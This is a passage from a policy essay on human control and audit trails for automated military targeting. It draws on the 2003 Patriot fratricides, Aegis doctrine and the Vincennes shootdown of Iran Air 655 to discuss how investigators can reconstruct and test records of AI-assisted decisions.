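The first was a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that label covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were broad enough to fit a jet descending to land. The battery also sent the coded signal that prompts friendly aircraft to identify themselves, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because of an equipment fault that its crew had no warning of.

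The Patriot crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the air traffic. Their training had covered general threats but not how to recognise false alarms. They fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

The symbol showed none of the facts that might have made the crew hesitate. The classification rested on one radar track, and the missing reply was weak evidence because a friendly aircraft with broken equipment wouldn't reply either. The battery was in a degraded state, and nobody had checked the track against aircraft due to land. Displaying those facts might have helped, but a crew that expects a missile to hit it within a minute has little time to read them.

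On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot destroyed the radar with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

Paul Scharre describes the second shootdown in *Army of None* (2018). On 2 April, Patriot operators saw what looked like a ballistic missile heading towards them. It was a false track, probably caused by interference between radars. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare, but the battery was in automatic firing mode and launched two missiles as soon as the launchers were ready. They hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

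In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles. The system had engaged all nine that threatened areas it was defending. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past more than 60 Patriot units, which gave the units millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. At a hypothetical rate of one fatal mistake per million chances, two million chances would produce two shootdowns.

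The board found that the friend-or-foe equipment had performed poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that units shared too little of their sensor data. It also criticised how crews used the Patriot. The system was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust it, an approach better suited to a mass missile attack than to airspace full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

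The US Navy's Aegis air defence system can also fire automatically, but the Navy has used it differently. According to Scharre, a ship's captain approves rules, called doctrine, that set which tracks Aegis may engage and how much it may do by itself. The crew can choose modes from manual to fully automatic, and can keep a switch set to prevent firing. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, similarly contrasts the Army, which trained crews to rely on the Patriot's automation, with the Navy, which kept more control with the crew.

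The comparison favours the Navy's practice but doesn't prove that the practice caused the better results, because Aegis ships also have larger crews, more senior officers and better sensors than a lone Patriot battery. Human control can also fail. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes misread ambiguous signals and shot down an Iranian airliner.

### Human approval or judgement upstream

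On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body in the US House of Representatives that holds hearings but cannot advance bills, heard from five witnesses. They came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, according to the commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. According to a summary by the Russian news site Lenta.ru, the article concluded that control depends on whether the person has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice.

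Human Rights Watch wants states to keep the speed and scale of military AI within its users' cognitive capacities. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is undefined.

In an earlier paper, ARI proposed a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. Five seconds might be long enough to stop an obvious mistake, but not to read the four lines about the lorry. At that pace, one person could approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes. The paper also proposed making suppliers demonstrate robustness and explainability before they win a contract, which would help more with target nominations.

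Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, takes the opposite view in an article for the Modern War Institute. Santoro argues that last-minute human approval is least reliable where the stakes are highest, because people under stress have no more information than the system and are less able to process it. Santoro's example is a white van that may or may not be carrying explosives. If soldiers can recognise a threat from systematic cues, such as the van's movements, engineers can in principle put those cues into a model. If the situation is too new for a model, Santoro doubts that a tired operator would do better.

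Any system has to trade missed threats against harm to innocent people. Santoro wants senior people to settle that balance in advance, through design, doctrine and rules of engagement. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as a drift in the pattern of engagements, rather than rely mainly on overruling individual decisions.

The Tornado case supports much of this argument. Narrower criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile, written before the war, would probably have protected the crew better than a minute's reflection in the battery. But the argument assumes that the operator knows no more than the system, and an operator reviewing a target nomination can often learn more. The analyst looking at the depot can ask for a new picture or call someone who knows the town, and there is usually time for this when the target is a fixed building.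 Monitoring for drift would not help, because one clinic listed as a depot doesn't change any overall pattern. Relying on upstream judgement therefore makes more sense for missile defence than for target nominations such as the one involving the lorry parked beside a building.

Anyone who relies on human approval needs a trace that records what the reviewer saw and did, what else the reviewer could have consulted, and whether a rejection actually stopped the nomination. The approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers are checking the nominations, since those who approve 98% of them may be receiving excellent nominations or may not be reading them. Including nominations with known errors in an exercise would distinguish the two cases.

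Those who move judgement earlier in the chain depend on the records behind each threshold. These records should also state which errors the designers accepted. Santoro would hold an engineer who ignored a known fault more responsible than one who made an honest mistake, and an investigator can't tell which happened without the test results from the time. After each strike, those who move judgement earlier also need to find out what was actually at the site, and they need to check a sample of the places where the system rejected a target. Without both checks, nobody can tell whether the system's errors match the balance its designers chose.

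## Reconstructing a past decision and testing the records

An operator has minutes to read a few lines of a trace, while an investigator may start years later, knowing only the decision, and has to work out what each part of the system did and which parts affected the outcome. The best test of the records is to reconstruct ordinary decisions in the same way, before anything has gone wrong.

### The steps of an investigation

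The investigator first has the suppliers and the unit stop automatic deletion, then copies the logs, weights, compiled build, settings and every version of the database entry. The drone's accelerator is taken out of service, because a repair or update could destroy evidence of a fault. All later analysis uses the copies, and hashes let others check that they haven't changed. The investigator should also interview the analyst and the commander separately, before either has seen the log, because reading it could change what they remember.

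Next, the investigator builds a timeline and notes each entry's source and possible clock error, so that readers can distinguish machine records from witnesses' recollections.

To rebuild the inputs, an investigator has to recover exactly what each part received, including the pixels, the depot entry as it was worded that day and the full request to the language model. The investigator also needs the settings, including which data sources and warnings were switched on. Marta Bo, a legal researcher, notes in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that targeting platforms let planners choose which datasets to use and can flag old data. Bo argues that configuring such a platform badly would itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions.

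The investigator then reruns each part, using the same build on the same kind of hardware. Each part should get its input from the log, not from the rerun of the part before it. Otherwise a small difference in the detector's scores could carry through to the summary, and the investigator couldn't tell which part had behaved differently. After that, the investigator can rerun the whole chain.

Finally, the investigator changes one input at a time to see which ones mattered.

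| Change (invented example) | Result of the rerun |
|---|---|
| None | Three sightings pass, and the summary places a military truck at a depot |
| Pass mark of 0.82 instead of 0.80 | Two sightings pass, so there is no track |
| Pass mark of 0.78 instead of 0.80 | Four sightings pass, and the summary is the same |
| Tracker needs four sightings instead of three | No track |
| Matching limit of 100 metres instead of 50 | Same match and same summary |
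| Depot entry corrected to "clinic" | The summary places the truck at a clinic |

The changes should be ones somebody might realistically have made. A pass mark of 0.99 would also have prevented the nomination, but that means little if nobody would have chosen it.

Changing one input at a time can miss a cause when another input has the same effect. Suppose the summary service also read the regional survey that had copied the depot label. Correcting either document alone might leave the word "depot" in the summary, so both errors would look harmless. The investigator can find such cases by changing inputs in pairs. Ten inputs make 45 pairs, a manageable number of reruns.

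The original analyst can't make the decision again under the same conditions, because they now know how the case ended. Instead, the investigator can recruit analysts who don't know the case and show the original screen to one group and the corrected screen to another. If 18 out of 20 nominate the target from the original screen and two out of 20 do so from the corrected one, the database entry probably mattered. This doesn't prove what the original analyst would have done with the corrected screen.

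### When the rerun does not match

The stored output remains the evidence of what happened, and a rerun only tests an explanation of it. If the rerun produces a different output, that is a reason to investigate further, not a sign that the log is false.

Suppose the log gives the lorry's second sighting a score of 0.81, but a rerun on a healthy chip gives 0.76. The investigator should run the same frame on the drone's own accelerator. If that gives 0.81, the chip is probably faulty. If it also gives 0.76, the investigator may have the wrong build or the wrong pixels, or the chip may have made an error that it rarely repeats.

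The language model's summary can vary between runs even when nothing is wrong, so the investigator learns little from one rerun. If the investigator sends the request 100 times and 70 summaries omit the review date, the original omission was normal behaviour. If none omits it, omissions probably occur less than 3% of the time. A change of model or a missing instruction would then explain the original omission better than chance would.

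If the supplier has retired the model, the investigator cannot rerun the request. The stored request and answer would still show that the model received the review date and left it out of its answer. But the investigator could no longer find out how often the model did this, or whether different instructions would have helped.

### The shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas, Iran, to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis air defence system had recorded its radar and computer data on magnetic tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led US Central Command's inquiry, which the Department of Defense published as *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

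The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew had the airline timetable, but the flight no longer matched it. About three minutes after takeoff, an operator saw an identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and word spread that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer called out that it might be an airliner, and the captain, Will Rogers, acknowledged him by raising a hand. The ship broadcast warnings and got no reply.

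Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Near the end of that time, a crew member repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending. The first missile hit the aircraft seven minutes and eight seconds after the ship's radar detected it.

A courier took the tapes to a Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, where staff signed for them on 6 July and made copies. Fogarty's team combined the tape data with testimony and logs from three ships into one timeline and underlined the events that came from the tapes. The altitudes on the tapes differed greatly from those some of the crew remembered.

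| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Altitude one crew member recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10, at missile launch | 12,950 | 7,800 |
| 8, at impact | 13,500 | 7,000 |

The tapes showed that the airliner climbed steadily until the missile hit it. The airliner was inside its air corridor and sent only a civilian identification code. Crew members on another US ship, the Sides, had also seen it climbing.

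The tapes also showed where one false memory came from. A supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet but placed it at the wrong moment. The airliner was at that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea. Nearly ten hours after the shootdown, an official message from the ship still gave the altitude as 7,800 feet and descending.

The F-14 code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground near the airport, though the investigators could not confirm this. The tapes showed that the operator selected the airliner's track while it was near the airport and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The identification equipment did not follow the aircraft automatically, so it was still receiving signals from the area around the airport. The investigators could work this out only because the system had recorded the operator's actions as well as the radar data.

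The investigation never established why the crew reported a descent. One possibility was that a crew member had called out the shrinking distance and others mistook it for altitude. Two Navy medical specialists suggested that, under stress, the crew member had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected. Three other crew members supported his report, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

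Engineers also could not extract the data from the display system, so nobody could determine what Rogers and his senior officers had done at the most important consoles. A modern trace that stores sensor data but not the operator's screen would have the same gap. Crews on other ships had heard the radio warnings, but there was no way to tell whether the airliner's pilots had.

Senior officers also disagreed about whether the false altitude had changed the decision. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, given the unanswered warnings and the battle with the gunboats. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. All three had the same tapes, which recorded what information existed but not how much weight Rogers gave it.

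### Testing the records before an incident

*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, by Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021), warns that AI principles are hard to turn into concrete actions. One such action for traceability is to pick past decisions at random and measure how long it takes to reconstruct them.

Small gaps add up along a chain. If each of the six automated parts in the invented chain records its hand-off 98% of the time, and the gaps are independent, the share of complete chains is

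0.98^6 ≈ 0.886

or 89%. Out of 1,000 nominations, about 114 would have at least one record missing. For 99% of chains to be complete, each part would have to record 99.83% of its hand-offs.

Gaps often occur together. If a full memory card stops all six parts from recording at once, as many as 98% of chains could be complete, more than if the gaps were independent. But the incomplete 2% might all come from the longest or most heavily jammed flights, whose records investigators are most likely to need.

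A perfect test result also leaves the true failure rate uncertain. Suppose examiners pick 60 nominations at random and successfully reconstruct all of them. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of no failures would be (1 − *p*)^60, which falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 4.9%. A single failure among the 60 would raise that limit to nearly 8%. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence would take 299 successful reconstructions without a failure.

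Examiners should draw the sample from a source other than the log, such as flight schedules, strike reports or the commander's own list of decisions, because a sample drawn from the log could never include a decision that the log missed entirely. The sample should include rejected nominations, and examiners should sample rare conditions separately. If 2% of nominations come from jammed flights, a random sample of 60 has a 30% chance of including none of them.

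The person doing the reconstruction should not have built the system or worked on the original case. The time is measured from the request until that person has answered the questions a trace must answer and, where possible, rerun the model. Examiners should report the failures and the slowest cases as well as the average time. If most cases take three hours but those involving the hosted language model take nine days, the supplier is probably causing the delay.

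A complete file can still be wrong, so some tests should use decisions from exercises, where observers wrote down what happened. Examiners can also alter a record in a test copy and see whether the reconstruction exposes the change.

### Signs of a poor trail

Some weaknesses are visible without reconstructing anything.

| Sign | How to check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A field has the same entry in almost every record | Count the different entries | The true value never changed |
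| Approvals come faster than anyone could read | Compare approval times with the length of the text | The reviewer had already read it on another screen |
| Records arrive in a burst, hours after the events | Compare the time of each event with the time of storage | The radio link was down |
| One login approves targets day and night | Compare logins with duty rosters | The officer worked a double shift |
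| No part ever reports an error | Compare the log with repair reports | The log covers only a few days |

To tell a default from a real value, an examiner can look for a case where the value should have changed. If every record lists the same maximum clock error, 0.3 seconds, even those from a flight that lost GPS for three hours, the software is probably filling in a constant.

Reading speed gives a rough test of whether reviewers read a summary before approving it. A 60-word summary takes about 15 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. If half of the approvals come within four seconds after the summary appears, reviewers are probably not reading it. A compulsory delay would lengthen approval times without making anyone read, so exercises with planted errors are the better test.

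### Who should examine the records

| Examiner | Advantage | What may be out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The unit | Has the logs and the people involved | Suppliers' prompts and filters, records on more secret networks |
| Its armed service | Has its own auditors and can compare units | Records of other services and allies |
| The Pentagon's inspector general | Has a legal right of access to staff and records | Files the supplier never handed over, some sensitive operations |
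| Congress | Can demand answers, withhold money and change the law | Anything the Pentagon delays or does not mention |
| A court, UN mission or other outside body | Has no stake in the Pentagon's reputation | Most classified records and suppliers' files |

A unit can run monthly tests, and the service's auditors can repeat a sample of them. After a death, someone outside the chain of command should lead the reconstruction. Fogarty, who led the investigation into the downing of the airliner, was on Crist's staff at Central Command, which also commanded the forces that shot it down.

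The inspector general has the strongest powers of the regular examiners. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) cites the office's legal authority to access any people and materials it considers necessary. The defense secretary can block an inquiry into sensitive operations or intelligence, but must then tell Congress.

Secrecy still limits who learns the results. The Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, from February 2026, is classified, and so is its only recommendation, which is still open. The public therefore cannot tell whether the evaluation found a serious problem in Maven, which, according to Croxton, all US combatant commands use.

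Contracts can keep information even from the Pentagon. In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) question whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to monitor proprietary systems. An article in Lawfare explains that the government's rights depend on who holds the contract and how the model reaches the user. A military that gets a model through another company's platform may therefore have no direct claim on the model developer's logs. Congress has told the intelligence agencies to draft model contract terms on technical data rights but, as Tech Policy Press points out, did not require the agencies to use them.

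Examiners also need to know which systems exist, because they can't sample a system that is missing from the inventory. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that the Pentagon's AI inventory left out classified activities and that the department had no overall plan for completing it. GAO closed its recommendation about the plan after the Pentagon produced a roadmap, but the roadmap doesn't show that the inventory is complete. GAO later checked the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies and excluded the Pentagon because it had recently reported on the department. The military's inventories remain secret, according to Toh and Ayoub, although unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects by 2023.

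Other audits have found gaps in policy and documentation. In 2024 the DoD inspector general set out to examine both the policies of the Pentagon's AI office and the AI products it acquired, but *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024) covered only strategy and policy, because those needed attention first. A charter due in June 2022 was still a draft two years later. The office issued a charter in November 2024, but the Pentagon told GAO in August 2026 that it would not finish the updated charter and a directive on who does what until about April 2027.

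An earlier audit found that the Project Maven team had monitored its contracts successfully but had not documented how, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication. Another found that Advana, a Pentagon data platform, lacked several required controls on its connections to the 437 systems that feed it, MeriTalk reported. Those connections are hand-offs, so the Advana audit is closer to a test of tracing than the other published findings, but it doesn't show whether anyone could reconstruct a decision that used the data.

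### Whether records lead to blame or to accountability

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash, even though the operator may have had little control over the system. Detailed records could make this worse. In the lorry example, the records show the analyst's name and the exact time of the click, but the pass mark came from a supplier long before.

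The Vincennes case partly supports Elish. When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the operators, not Aegis. The official opinion was that Aegis had "functioned as designed", but the design had contributed to the errors. The large screens in front of the senior officers could not show altitude, and the identification equipment did not follow the selected aircraft. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look into changing both.

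Keeping fewer records would not protect operators, who would still be the most visible people in the chain. It would be better to record designers' choices as thoroughly as the analyst's click, and to require inquiries to test those choices before blaming anyone, as the reruns for the lorry tested the pass mark. The US Air Force separates safety investigations of crashes, in which witnesses can speak confidentially, from investigations that may lead to discipline. Inquiries into AI could separate the two in the same way, since people who expect every entry to count against them will write as little as possible.

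Another objection is that even complete records may have no consequences. Fogarty recommended no discipline. Crist gave the ship's senior air warfare officer a letter of censure for passing on the altitude reports unchecked, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn. Carlucci promised psychological testing for operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without accepting liability.

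The tapes corrected the public account. Crowe had first said that the aircraft was diving, was travelling at over 500 miles an hour and was outside its usual air corridor. Fogarty's report contradicted all three claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Without the tapes, several witnesses and an official message would have supported the false version. People who think the Pentagon was too lenient can now cite facts that it published itself.

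This benefit depends on publication. Members of Congress asked for the Minab findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). By October the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). A law could set a deadline for giving such findings to Congress and publishing an unclassified version. It could also require written reasons whenever the Pentagon decides to discipline no one.
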